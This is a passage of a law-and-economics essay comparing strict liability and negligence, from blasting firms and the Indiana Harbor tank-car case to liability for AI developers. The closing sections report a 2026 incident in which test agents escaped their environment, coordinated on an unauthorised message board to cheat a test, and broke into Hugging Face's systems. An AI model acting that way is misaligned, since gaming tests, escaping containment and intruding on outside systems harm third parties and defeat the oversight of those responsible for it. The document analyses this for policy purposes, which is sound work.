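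One farmer starts each of these fires, and a farmer who prevents a fire saves the whole cost of the damage it would have done. With the two driverless cars, by contrast, the owners' payments to each other cancelled out.

### Anything that due care leaves out

Training that courts cannot see raises the same problem as excessive mileage. Shavell observed in 1980 that the activity level causes this problem only because due care leaves it out, and that injurers will also tend to choose badly on anything else due care leaves out. His example, which he took from Posner, was research into safer technology. If due care does not cover how much research a firm does, the firm will probably do too little.

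For instance, a blasting firm that does fifty jobs a year might be able to spend $100,000 on research and develop a method that prevents $3,000 of harm on each job at no extra cost. The method would prevent $150,000 of harm in its first year. But a firm that already meets the standard of care doesn't pay for that harm, so it gains nothing by preventing it. If the new method were more expensive to use, the research could leave the firm worse off, because a court might start to require the method.

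Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, turns Shavell's observation into a definition, with care as the precautions that the negligence test covers and activity level as those it leaves out. He thinks the usual distinction is unclear in cases such as a man cycling home from work, who can take a long, safe cycle path or a short, dangerous road. Taking the road often could count as too much of a risky activity or as too little care. Under Dari Mattiacci's definition, the choice of route is a matter of care if a court would consider it when deciding whether the man was negligent, and part of his activity level otherwise.

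This makes the training of a blasting crew part of the firm's activity level, which can sound odd. But the boundary between care and activity level depends on what courts examine, so it can move. If someone invented a reliable test of a crew's skill, courts could start to require proper training. Courts also sometimes rule on whether a person should have done something at all. Dari Mattiacci cites the case of a man who died after going onto a railway line to save a child. The jury did not find him negligent, though it presumably would have if he had been saving a kitten.

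Courts may have good reason to leave a precaution out of the negligence test. Examining more precautions makes cases more expensive and errors more likely, so in Dari Mattiacci's model a court should add one only if the better incentives are worth the extra cost. Training the blasting firm's crew prevents $6,000 of harm per job and costs $2,000, a net gain of $4,000. If including training in the test would add more than $4,000 per job to legal costs, courts should ignore it. A negligence rule that ignores training may therefore be the best negligence rule available and still do worse than strict liability.

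### When victims are harder to check

Strict liability creates a similar problem with victims. A pedestrian who expects a strictly liable driver to pay has no financial reason to wear reflective clothing at night if a court is unlikely to ask about it. Under negligence the pedestrian has a financial reason to wear it, because careful drivers owe nothing.

Shavell thinks the precautions that courts cannot observe usually matter more on the injurer's side. A blasting firm makes many technical choices, while its neighbours can do little except keep away and protect their property. A court can judge the neighbours' conduct fairly well. Like pedestrians, they also want to avoid injury whatever the law says, though that reason for care is missing when only property is at risk. Shavell presents this comparison of the two sides as a plausible intuition and does not measure how much either side's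 care would change.

Dari Mattiacci gives an example in which negligence works better even though the injurer creates more of the danger. He supposes that a court can easily check a nineteenth-century railway's precautions, but not the care people take when crossing the line. Negligence leads the railway to take all its precautions, and people who cross also have reason to be careful because they bear their own losses. Industrial processes later became more complicated and more expensive for courts to investigate, which Dari Mattiacci suggests may help explain why the law moved towards strict liability for industrial accidents and defective products.

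### Measuring the harm

Shavell writes that to apply strict liability, courts need to know only "the magnitude of the harm that came about", though he notes in a footnote that he is setting causation aside. Even then, the firm's care depends on how well the court measures the harm.

Now suppose the firm pays damages equal to d times the true harm. Under strict liability, the barrier saves the firm $5,000 × d and costs $1,000, so the firm builds it only if d is more than 1/5. Training saves $6,000 × d and costs $2,000, so the firm trains the crew only if d is more than 1/3.

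The table compares the results with those under a negligence rule that makes a firm without a barrier liable for all the harm it causes. Under that rule, the firm can avoid expected damages of $20,000 × d by spending $1,000, so it builds the barrier if d is more than 1/20.

| Damages as a fraction of true harm | Precautions under strict liability | Total cost to society | Precautions under negligence | Total cost to society |
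|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/3 | Barrier and training | $12,000 | Barrier | $16,000 |
| Between 1/5 and 1/3 | Barrier | $16,000 | Barrier | $16,000 |
| Between 1/20 and 1/5 | None | $20,000 | Barrier | $16,000 |
| Less than 1/20 | None | $20,000 | None | $20,000 |

So if courts award only a tenth of the true harm, strict liability leads to less care than negligence. This result depends on how damages are measured. If a negligent firm owed damages only for the $5,000 of harm that the barrier would have prevented, it would build the barrier only if d were more than 1/5, as under strict liability.

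Excessive damages have less effect on care in this example. The second barrier costs $1,000 and prevents $500 of harm, so a strictly liable firm will build it only if damages are more than twice the true harm. But excessive damages make each job more expensive. With a barrier and a trained crew, precautions and expected damages come to $12,000 a job if courts measure harm correctly, and to $16,500 if damages are 50 per cent too high. The higher cost will prevent some worthwhile jobs.

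Errors in damages that average out don't matter in this model, because a risk-neutral firm considers only what it expects to pay. But a court may consistently leave out one kind of harm. Suppose neighbours can claim for broken windows but not for fear, and that $4,500 of the $6,000 of harm that training prevents is fear. Training then saves the firm only $1,500 in damages, which is less than the training costs, so the firm doesn't train the crew, even if the court values every window correctly. Injurers under strict liability therefore ignore harms that damages leave out, just as injurers under negligence ignore precautions that the standard of due care leaves out.

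If a court knows that only one victim in four sues, it could quadruple the damages to make up the shortfall. Calfee and Craswell show that under negligence with full damages, this remedy can make injurers too careful, because the chance of avoiding liability altogether already gives them an extra reason to take care. In some cases the court should reduce the damages instead. Under strict liability, quadrupling works if one victim in four sues however the firm behaves, and if the firm can afford to pay.

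### Working out who caused the harm

A court applying strict liability also has to decide which losses the injurer must pay for, as Ben-Shahar (1997) explains in *Causation and Forseeability*. If the court leaves out accidents that the firm could have prevented, the firm takes too little care. Including losses that would have happened anyway, such as cracks from natural subsidence, doesn't change the firm's care, because more care would not reduce those losses. But the firm may turn down worthwhile jobs because it has to pay for harm that the blasting did not cause.

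The court needs a definition of cause to make this decision. In an American case from 1899, a speeding streetcar reached a tree just as the tree fell. At a lower speed the streetcar would have been somewhere else and the accident would not have happened, so under one definition the speeding was a cause. Under a second definition, a cause must make such accidents more likely. Speeding did not do that, because trees can fall anywhere along the route. Economists who study incentives generally care about the second definition, since an injurer deciding how to behave can only consider which accidents are likely.

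Even with an agreed definition, the evidence may be poor. Suppose two firms blast in the same valley, the smaller one causes 40 per cent of the damage, and nobody can tell which firm cracked a particular wall. Courts usually require the victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the damage, so the smaller firm never pays and has no financial reason to take care. The larger firm pays for all the damage, including the 40 per cent that it didn't cause.

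One remedy is to make each firm pay a share of every loss equal to the probability that it was responsible. The smaller firm then pays 40 per cent of all the losses, which equals the harm it causes. An American court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about the drug DES, by dividing liability among the manufacturers by market share.

Ben-Shahar reports Marino's objection that fixed shares weaken the incentive to take care. If the smaller firm trains its crew and prevents $6,000 of harm, its own damages fall by only $2,400, and the other firm saves the rest. The training costs $2,000, so it is still worthwhile for the smaller firm. But a firm with a 30 per cent share would save only $1,800 and would not train its crew.

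A trained crew is less likely to have caused the damage, so the court would have to reduce the firm's share of the blame to give it the full benefit of training. The court would then have to judge the training, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Sharing liability may also discourage safety research, since other firms benefit from the discoveries. Some writers therefore suggest that it might work better to hold the firm best placed to do the research fully liable.

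In other cases, two injurers cause more harm together than they would separately. In Ben-Shahar's example, two fires start independently and combine to destroy a field. The first alone had a 10 per cent chance of destroying it, the second alone 20 per cent, and the two together 50 per cent. Rizzo and Arnold proposed that each party be liable for its own separate risk and half of the extra 20 percentage points. Critics replied that courts cannot determine by logic alone how to divide the extra risk, and should choose a division by its effect on incentives.

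As with drivers and pedestrians, no division of the loss gives both parties the right incentive. If the second fire is already burning, the first adds 30 percentage points to the risk, and if the first is already burning, the second adds 40. The parties would together have to pay for 70 percentage points for each to take full account of the risk it adds, but the total risk is only 50.

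## The leaking chemical tank car: how an American court used the argument

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), an American appeal court drew on Shavell's work on activity levels to decide whether a chemical company was strictly liable for a leak. Judge Richard Posner, who had championed the Hand formula as a scholar, wrote the opinion. He agreed that strict liability can change dangerous activities in ways that negligence cannot, but ruled that negligence was good enough for this leak. The case is now standard in American torts courses, and Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints the opinion.

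### Twenty thousand gallons of acrylonitrile

American Cyanamid made acrylonitrile, a liquid used in acrylic fibres, plastics and dyes. On 2 January 1979, at its plant in Louisiana, it loaded 20,000 gallons into a leased railway tank car bound for another of its plants, in New Jersey. The Missouri Pacific Railroad took the car to a yard just south of Chicago. The yard belonged to the Indiana Harbor Belt, a small switching railway that was to pass the car on to a third railway, Conrail. A few hours after the car arrived on 9 January, workers saw liquid gushing from an outlet at the bottom whose lid had broken. They took two hours to stop the leak.

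Acrylonitrile is highly toxic, catches fire easily and may cause cancer. According to the trial court's opinion, *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (Northern District of Illinois, 1987), a cargo plane could carry ten gallons of petrol but only a quart of acrylonitrile, and workers at the yard used brass tools to avoid sparks. The trial judge, Moran, put the spill at 2,000 to 4,000 gallons, while Posner put it at about a quarter of the load. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours. The state then ordered the switching railway to clean up the site, which cost $981,022.75.

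Indiana Harbor sued Cyanamid for the money, claiming that Cyanamid had maintained the tank car negligently. It also claimed that Cyanamid was liable even if it had been careful, because shipping acrylonitrile in bulk through the Chicago area was an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability in American law. Moran accepted the second claim and awarded the full amount. Posner's court reversed him, so Indiana Harbor had to prove negligence.

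### From a reservoir to six factors

The law on abnormally dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mines. In the judgment that the House of Lords upheld in 1868, Justice Blackburn wrote that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril".

American courts disagreed about *Rylands* at first. Massachusetts and Minnesota soon imposed strict liability on similar grounds, while New York, New Jersey, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania rejected the case in the 1870s and 1880s. Shavell reports that most states had accepted some version of its rule by the early 1900s. Courts applied the rule to nitroglycerine that exploded and shattered windows, a farmer's cesspool that fouled a well, and ice that fell from a hotel's observation tower onto a roof.

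By the time of the Cyanamid case, courts often looked to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to others;
- the likelihood that the harm will be great;
- the inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care;
- how uncommon the activity is;
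- how inappropriate it is to the place where it happens;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Moran thought the place mattered most. The yard adjoined a residential area, so a leak there could do far more harm than the same leak in open country. He also held that reasonable care could not eliminate the risk of a spill. Cyanamid argued that shipping acrylonitrile was common because it happened almost every day, but Moran looked at how many people did it, and very few ship 20,000 gallons of it.

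### Posner's argument

Posner explained the six factors with a New York case from 1822, *Guille v. Swan*. A man in a hot-air balloon came down by accident in a vegetable garden in New York City, and the crowd that rushed to rescue him trampled the vegetables. The balloonist had not been careless, since nobody at the time could steer a balloon to a precise landing, but the court made him pay for the vegetables.

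Posner treated negligence as the normal rule, which courts have no need to abandon when care can prevent the accidents. But more care would not have helped the balloonist, who could have avoided the damage only by flying somewhere less crowded, flying less often, or giving up ballooning. Like the careful motorist, he had no reason to consider any of these changes under negligence. Strict liability would have given him a reason, and Posner cited Shavell's 1980 article for this point. The more likely and serious the accidents are, the stronger the case for strict liability.

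Posner then applied the argument to the leak. Acrylonitrile does not corrode tank cars, so nothing about the chemical made a leak likely. The leak was caused by the carelessness of Cyanamid, the Missouri Pacific, Indiana Harbor or the car's owner, or some combination of them. If companies maintain their tank cars carefully, Posner wrote, the danger of a spill is negligible. He therefore saw no strong reason to replace negligence with strict liability.

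### Could a court find the carelessness?

This conclusion follows only if a court can usually tell who was careless. If it can't, a company may neglect its tank cars for the same reason that the blasting firm left its crew untrained.

Suppose, using invented figures, that checking the outlet costs Cyanamid $50 a shipment and cuts the expected harm from $400 to $10. Posner's reasoning would favor negligence here, because a careful company leaves almost no risk. But if the victims of a leak could prove a missed check only one time in ten, skipping the check would save Cyanamid $50 and add only $40 in expected damages. Cyanamid would skip the check, and the expected harm would stay at $400. Under strict liability, the check would save Cyanamid $390 in expected damages, so it would pay the $50.

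The later proceedings suggest that negligence was hard to prove. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, reports that when the case returned to the trial court, Indiana Harbor asked for judgment on negligence without a full trial. Cyanamid replied with some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car, and the court refused the request. Indiana Harbor might still have won at trial, but the carelessness was less obvious than Posner's opinion implied. Sykes points out that when several companies have handled the same tank car, a victim may be sure that one of them was negligent and still be unable to recover from any of them.

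Posner did recognise that evidence can disappear. He distinguished the leak from *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, a Washington State case in which the court imposed strict liability after a petrol tanker exploded and may have destroyed the evidence of what went wrong. Simons, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, doubts that lost evidence is a good reason for strict liability. Courts can already infer negligence from the kind of accident, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, or make the injurer prove that it was careful. Simons thinks these remedies are better for someone who wants a negligence rule to work, because they still let a careful injurer escape liability. They would be harder to use here, because even if the broken lid proved that someone had been negligent, it did not show which of the four companies was responsible.

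Shavell would interpret the factor about reasonable care differently. He would count the danger that remains when injurers do what courts in practice accept as careful, rather than the danger that would remain if an all-knowing court could enforce every useful precaution. With the invented figures, Posner's version of the test gives $10 and Shavell's gives close to $400.

### Making railways pay

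Shavell uses the transport of dangerous materials by rail as one of his main examples of an activity that should carry strict liability. Crude oil can spill and burn, and chlorine can escape and form a lethal cloud. He lists many precautions that courts cannot police well, including crew training, the attention drivers pay to signals and track, route choice, yard location, and investment in safer tank cars. He also lists sealing tank cars, which is close to what failed at Indiana Harbor's yard.

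He also expects strict liability to reduce dangerous rail traffic, mainly by raising the price of shipping. Customers might buy from nearer suppliers, switch to safer materials, or send their goods by barge or pipeline. People living near the tracks can do little to protect themselves, so he sees little risk that compensation would make them careless.

Switching to another form of transport is an improvement only if the alternative is safer or its price also includes the harm it does. If railways were strictly liable and lorries were not, a shipper might move acrylonitrile by road because somebody else would bear the damages there.

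Shavell's proposal also concerns railways, whereas Indiana Harbor was a railway suing the company that had sent the chemical. In earlier cases, courts had refused to hold railways strictly liable for dangerous goods because the law obliges railways to accept them. Posner did not think this was a reason to hold the shipper strictly liable instead. He doubted that chemical companies would become "students of railroading" to plan the safest route.

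That is a fair objection about routes but less convincing for the tank car, which Cyanamid had leased, maintained and filled. Posner admitted that Cyanamid was more involved than most shippers, but noted that neither Indiana Harbor nor Moran had relied on this.

Sykes thinks the court could have reached the same result more easily. Indiana Harbor was linked by a chain of contracts to Cyanamid, and had agreed to handle hazardous chemicals in its yard. Sykes would have paid more attention to whether it had accepted the risk, a defence that Moran rejected and Posner did not discuss. A railway can charge more for dangerous cargo, or insist that the shipper cover the cost of any leaks. The families who had to leave their homes could do neither, so a ruling about Indiana Harbor's losses is a poor guide to who should pay for the families' losses.

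### Deciding where the trains should go

Moran had found Chicago an inappropriate place for the shipment. Posner replied that American railways run through hubs, all of them in metropolitan areas, so a route around the cities might be longer or use worse track, and either would make an accident more likely. He suggested that the housing beside the yard might be the inappropriate use of the land, and compared it to building a home between the runways at O'Hare, Chicago's main airport.

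When Posner compared the routes, he made a judgment that strict liability would have left to the companies. Sykes observes that Posner in effect ruled that shipping chemicals through cities was not negligent, then used that ruling as a reason strict liability was unnecessary. Sykes considers the location factor a mistake, and asks why a court that can decide a place is inappropriate for an activity can't also decide that choosing the place was negligent.

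Stephen Gilles, a tort scholar, objects more broadly that negligence law sometimes regulates whether people should undertake an activity at all. Simons notes that the newer *Restatement (Third)* accepts this possibility, since an activity's value can affect whether engaging in it is negligent. A court could have held that nobody should fly a balloon over a crowded city, however skilfully. If courts did this regularly, Posner would have less reason to want strict liability for balloonists.

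But such rulings seem to be exceptional. Shavell quotes a comment in the *Restatement (Third)* that negligence claims about an actor's "entire activity are uncommon". It is also easier for a court to rule on whether to do something than on how much of it to do. A judge can more easily see that a city is a bad place for an uncontrollable balloon than work out how many tank cars of acrylonitrile should pass through Chicago each year. Gilles's point therefore weakens the usual claim that negligence ignores activity levels, but it hardly applies to the motorist who makes four reasonable trips when two would be better.

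### The rule about uncommon activities

The *Restatement (Third)*, which the American Law Institute published in 2010, replaces the six factors with two conditions. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is "not one of common usage". Anyone who wanted courts to treat AI development as abnormally dangerous would have to show that it meets both conditions.

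Blasting is the standard example. In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), the owner of a wrecked garage in Brooklyn sued contractors who had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet away. She did not try to prove that they had been careless, and New York's highest court held that she didn't need to. The court treated the issue as who should bear the cost of blasting, not whether blasting was proper. A lower court still had to consider whether the blast had caused the damage, because the contractors' expert blamed poor maintenance.

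Shavell accepts the first condition, since strict liability can prevent more harm where a lot of it remains under a negligence rule. He rejects the second. If strict liability would make a blasting firm train its crew, it would do so whether or not other firms in the area also blast. If anything, strict liability should matter more for common dangerous activities, because they cause more accidents. Suppose keeping a poisonous snake endangers the neighbours as much as driving endangers cyclists. American law makes the few snake owners strictly liable but exempts millions of drivers. Shavell thinks the law would do less damage if it exempted the snake owners and made the drivers strictly liable.

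He also states this argument formally. Suppose total welfare is the sum W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ, with one term for each injurer and the people it endangers. If each term depends only on those people and on that injurer's liability rule, the best rule for one injurer can't depend on how many others there are. This assumption is reasonable for firms that blast in different towns, but less so for injurers who endanger one another, as drivers do, and Shavell leaves collisions between cars out of his proposal.

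The second condition excludes more activities than it seems to. An activity can count as common if a large share of the population does it, as with driving, or if a single company's pipes or wires run throughout a town. Shavell reports that courts have found it common to operate a dam, store petroleum, display fireworks and transport hazardous substances, though they have sometimes classed such activities as uncommon. The classification depends largely on how a court describes the activity. Moran called the shipment uncommon because few people send acrylonitrile by the tank car, but he might have decided otherwise if he had counted everyone who sends dangerous goods by rail.

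### A condition from 1938

The American Law Institute introduced the second condition in its first *Restatement of Torts* in 1938. A restatement is supposed to summarise existing law, so Shavell looked for earlier sources. He examined 163 American strict liability cases decided up to 1938, the main treatises and several articles, and found the condition in none of them. Courts had held people strictly liable for common things such as cesspools and straying livestock.

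Shavell also searched the minutes of the advisers who drafted the restatement. He found no mention of the condition in those from 1925 to 1933, and the volumes for 1934 to 1938 are missing from Harvard's library. A draft from August 1934 contains a version of the condition, so the advisers may well have discussed it in the years for which the minutes are missing. He guesses that they wanted a simple way to limit strict liability. Judges had long worried that strict liability would hold back useful industry, and one wrote in 1873, "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads."

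No other country seems to have the same condition. In England, where courts still follow *Rylands*, the House of Lords decided a case about a tannery whose chemicals had polluted Cambridge's water. The tannery escaped liability because it could not have foreseen the pollution, but the court said that the widespread use of such chemicals in tanning would not have protected it. French courts hold people strictly liable for harm done by almost any object under their control, and their leading decision, from 1930, concerned a delivery lorry that hit a girl.

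This comparison is stronger for some countries than for others. German courts leave nearly all strict liability to the legislature, and Australian courts hardly use it, so neither has much need for a rule that limits it. France is the best evidence that a legal system can apply strict liability to everyday activities, and Shavell knows of no particular concern there about the amount or cost of litigation.

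### Defences of the condition

The traditional objection to strict liability is that it would discourage valuable activities. Shavell replies that people will give up only activities worth less to them than the harm those activities cause. This reply is incomplete when an activity also benefits outsiders. Suppose a blasting job does $5,000 of harm to the neighbours but brings the town $1,000 of benefits that the firm can't charge for. Ideally the firm would pay $4,000, but strict liability makes it pay $5,000 and negligence makes it pay nothing. Shavell would combine strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy, but this requires someone to estimate the benefits.

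Posner and his co-author William Landes offer almost the opposite defence, that people value common activities so highly that strict liability would hardly reduce them. Shavell suspects that they have confused the total value of an activity with its value to each person. Dog owners as a group get far more pleasure from their pets than snake owners do, but a particular snake owner may be just as devoted. Most people can also do a little less of something they value, or do it more safely.

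Other writers point out that people are more alert to familiar dangers. This alertness may well make common activities safer, but a court already accounts for it under the first condition, when it considers how much danger remains.

In 1972, George Fletcher gave the best-known defence of a rule like this, based on fairness. He argued that injurers should be strictly liable when they impose a much greater risk on others than those others impose on them. A blasting firm endangers its neighbours, who pose no comparable risk to the firm. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so a driver should be liable only for negligence. The *Restatement (Third)* gives a similar explanation for exempting common activities, and adds that their benefits tend to be widely shared.

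Neither idea fits the condition very well. Gas companies and railways impose risks on people who impose almost none in return, yet courts can treat both activities as common. Simons finds it just as hard to say which activities have widely shared benefits. Blasting may lower the cost of buildings that everyone uses, and a dog mainly benefits its owner, yet the law is stricter about blasting. He concludes that the reasons in the *Restatement (Third)* would justify applying strict liability much more broadly than it allows.

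The farmers who burn off undergrowth are a harder case for Fletcher. Because they endanger one another equally, his principle would make them pay only for negligence, even though strict liability would leave each of them $400 a year better off. Fletcher considers such effects irrelevant to what fairness requires, so the example doesn't refute him on his own terms, but it shows that a rule he considers fair can leave everyone it applies to worse off.

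## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: strict liability for an AI developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

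OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days in total, and they published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for the test's answers, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

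OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. By 29 July, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, had counted at least four breaches of outside systems. He described the known loss of data as fairly benign because the agents had taken answers to a test. He cited a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

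### What a court could see

A court could judge some of OpenAI's decisions fairly easily. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the behaviour that led to the attack to May. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. Hugging Face's lawyers could ask why OpenAI did not use those guardrails during the test, and a court could weigh the burden of using them against the risk, as the Hand formula suggests. On these facts, Hugging Face would have a plausible claim in negligence.

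Hugging Face might have known little of this if OpenAI had not investigated and published the results. Even with OpenAI's full cooperation, a court would find it hard to judge other precautions, such as how well staff built the barriers around the agents, how thoroughly they tested them, and how much the company spent on research into why its models cheat. OpenAI could show that it had tested the barriers, just as a blasting firm could show that it had trained its crew. The court would then have to decide whether another month of testing would have been worth the delay, and few people outside the company could help it answer that question.

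An AI developer's activity level includes how many agents it runs, how long it runs them, and how widely it deploys its models. In the motorist's case, harm rose in proportion to the number of trips, but when agents can help one another, harm may rise faster than the number of agents. Suppose expected harm is proportional to the number of pairs of agents. Doubling the number of agents from 600 to 1,200 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so if 600 agents create $1 million of expected harm, 1,200 create about $4 million.

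The second 600 agents therefore add $3 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would run them only if it expected to learn something worth more than that. A developer that had taken due care would ignore the $3 million. A regulator that charged a fee per agent, based on the harm from the smaller run, would charge only $1 million for them.

The table compares what a court would have to decide about the attack under each rule.

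| Question for the court | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI's agents cause the loss, and how large was it? | Yes | Yes |
| Which kinds of loss can the victim claim for? | Yes | Yes |
| Which safeguards should OpenAI have used, and at what cost? | Yes | No |
| What did its staff know before the attack? | Yes | No |
| Would the missing safeguards have prevented the loss? | Yes | No |
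| Should Hugging Face have protected itself better? | Yes, if the law reduces damages for a careless victim | Yes, if the law allows that defence |
| Is this the kind of activity that carries strict liability? | No | Yes |

Both Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, and Porcaro see the shorter list under strict liability as an advantage in such a technical field.

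In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence and thinks such worries are exaggerated. Courts that hear claims about car design look at the manufacturer's policies, its decisions about when to sell, and the accident rate. The paper argues that they can do the same for AI without understanding how a model works internally, just as they judge whether people were careless without understanding the brain. This is convincing for the warning signs and the missing guardrails, but less so for the depth of testing, because nobody has the equivalent of a fatality rate for a model that its developer has never released.

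### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued since 2024 that courts should treat frontier AI development (the training and deployment of the most capable models) as abnormally dangerous. His main argument is that he expects courts not to examine the decision to build or deploy a model at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that a court hearing a road accident case will not ask whether the driver needed an SUV or whether the trip was worth making. A developer that does all the usual testing and training before releasing a model would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

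Weil adds that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. The usual precautions may therefore leave a lot of danger, and the responsible decision may be to delay deployment. Under strict liability, a developer would have reason to wait if the expected harm from deployment exceeded its expected gain. Weil also thinks strict liability would encourage developers to look for new precautions, since negligence requires only established ones.

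Weil restated his position in a manuscript dated 8 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were using their message board. In the passages Ramakrishnan quotes, he concentrates on failures from emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. A court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken against such a failure, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

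Ramakrishnan replies that a court could find that releasing the model was itself negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case from 1951 about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they can't play without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that released a dangerous model and then said nobody could have predicted its behaviour. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence; developers say that they took reasonable precautions.

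Ramakrishnan is probably right that negligence law can cover a reckless decision to release a model. But a court that can forbid a release may still be unable to say that a developer should have run 600 agents instead of 1,200. The defence that developers actually use, that they tested the model thoroughly, also supports Weil's position, because outsiders can't easily check that claim.

The attack only partly supports Weil's argument. If OpenAI's ordinary guardrails would have detected it, a court could name a precaution the company should have taken. Later failures may fit his argument better. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

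Weil would also need to persuade the courts. Porcaro, who supports strict liability for advanced AI, notes that courts have traditionally decided whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by its risk of injury and property damage. Hugging Face's known losses were mainly data and the effort of responding to the attack. Porcaro thinks judges or state legislatures could extend the category.

### The pauses of 2026

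Developers reduced their activity after the attack. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, a rival developer, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Associated Press.

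These were cuts in activity level of the kind that strict liability is supposed to encourage, but no court had ordered either company to pay damages for these incidents. The companies may have feared future lawsuits, new laws or bad publicity, or they may have wanted to avoid more harm. The pauses show that a developer can cut back when it wants to. They do not confirm the economists' prediction that liability would make it do so, or show whether the cuts were the right size.

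### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would have to pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit, because the models may benefit many people who never pay the developer. Developers would then hold back useful models or make them less useful.

Shavell would add a subsidy to strict liability in such cases, as with the blasting job that also benefited the town. Weil agrees and points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars on grants and tax credits for innovation. He sees letting developers avoid paying for harm as a badly aimed subsidy, because it rewards risky projects as well as useful ones.

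Ramakrishnan has a good answer to this. A developer makes many decisions about what its model will do, and a general subsidy doesn't affect them. Suppose, with invented figures, that answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine earns a developer $2 million a year. The answers also give the public $5 million in benefits that the developer can't charge for, and cause $3 million in expected harm. Society gains $4 million if the model answers, but a strictly liable developer loses $1 million, so it trains the model to refuse.

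A $5 million grant for AI research would not change that decision, because the developer would receive the grant whether or not the model answered. Only a subsidy for answering these questions would work, and Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to create thousands of such subsidies or administer them well. Under negligence, a court could find the answers reasonable because of their benefits, and the developer would keep providing them.

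But the court would then have to estimate the $5 million public benefit, which is also needed to set the subsidy. It would also have to notice if the benefit were too small. If it were only $500,000, the answers would do more harm than good, and a developer that expected the court to overlook this would provide them anyway. Negligence has an advantage here only if courts can judge the benefits of what a model does better than they can judge the developer's testing.

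The objection also applies much more strongly to what a model does for the public than to how a developer contains it, because a better barrier around a test takes nothing away from users of the finished product. Weil expects liability to mainly affect precautions like this, which reduce the danger without giving up much of the benefit.

Tests also have benefits, since a developer that finds a dangerous ability can deal with it before release. If developers were strictly liable only for accidents during testing, they might test too little. If they were also strictly liable for harm from released models, they would have reason to run any test that saved more in later damages than it risked at the time. They would still undervalue discoveries that made other companies' models safer. Weil accepts that liability cannot solve this problem, and would use prizes and public funding for safety research.

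### Where strict liability would begin

Limiting strict liability to the most dangerous uses of AI could protect ordinary uses. A model's ability to send emails quickly may help a criminal, but few people would call it abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan contrasts it with the ability to design new pathogens, which is a better candidate for strict liability.

He doubts that courts could draw the line consistently. If the ability to attack a power grid counts as abnormally dangerous, courts must also decide whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software does, and then the ability to find them in simple software. These abilities differ in how much risk they pose, and courts judge how much risk is acceptable when they apply negligence. The answer may also change once many models can find software flaws, because releasing another may then help defenders more than attackers.

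The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, proposes a more definite boundary in a model bill. Under Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers would be strictly liable if a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations caused a catastrophe. The bill defines this as any of the following, in one event or over twelve months:

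- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- serious injury to at least 500;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

A judge can count deaths more easily than assess the quality of a test environment, though someone still has to decide what makes a disruption "significant". Judging by the losses known so far, the bill would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Existing law would still apply to harm below the bill's threshold, and victims would usually have to prove negligence. A developer would therefore have little extra reason to take hidden precautions against smaller accidents, unless those precautions also reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

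### Would liability discourage investigation?

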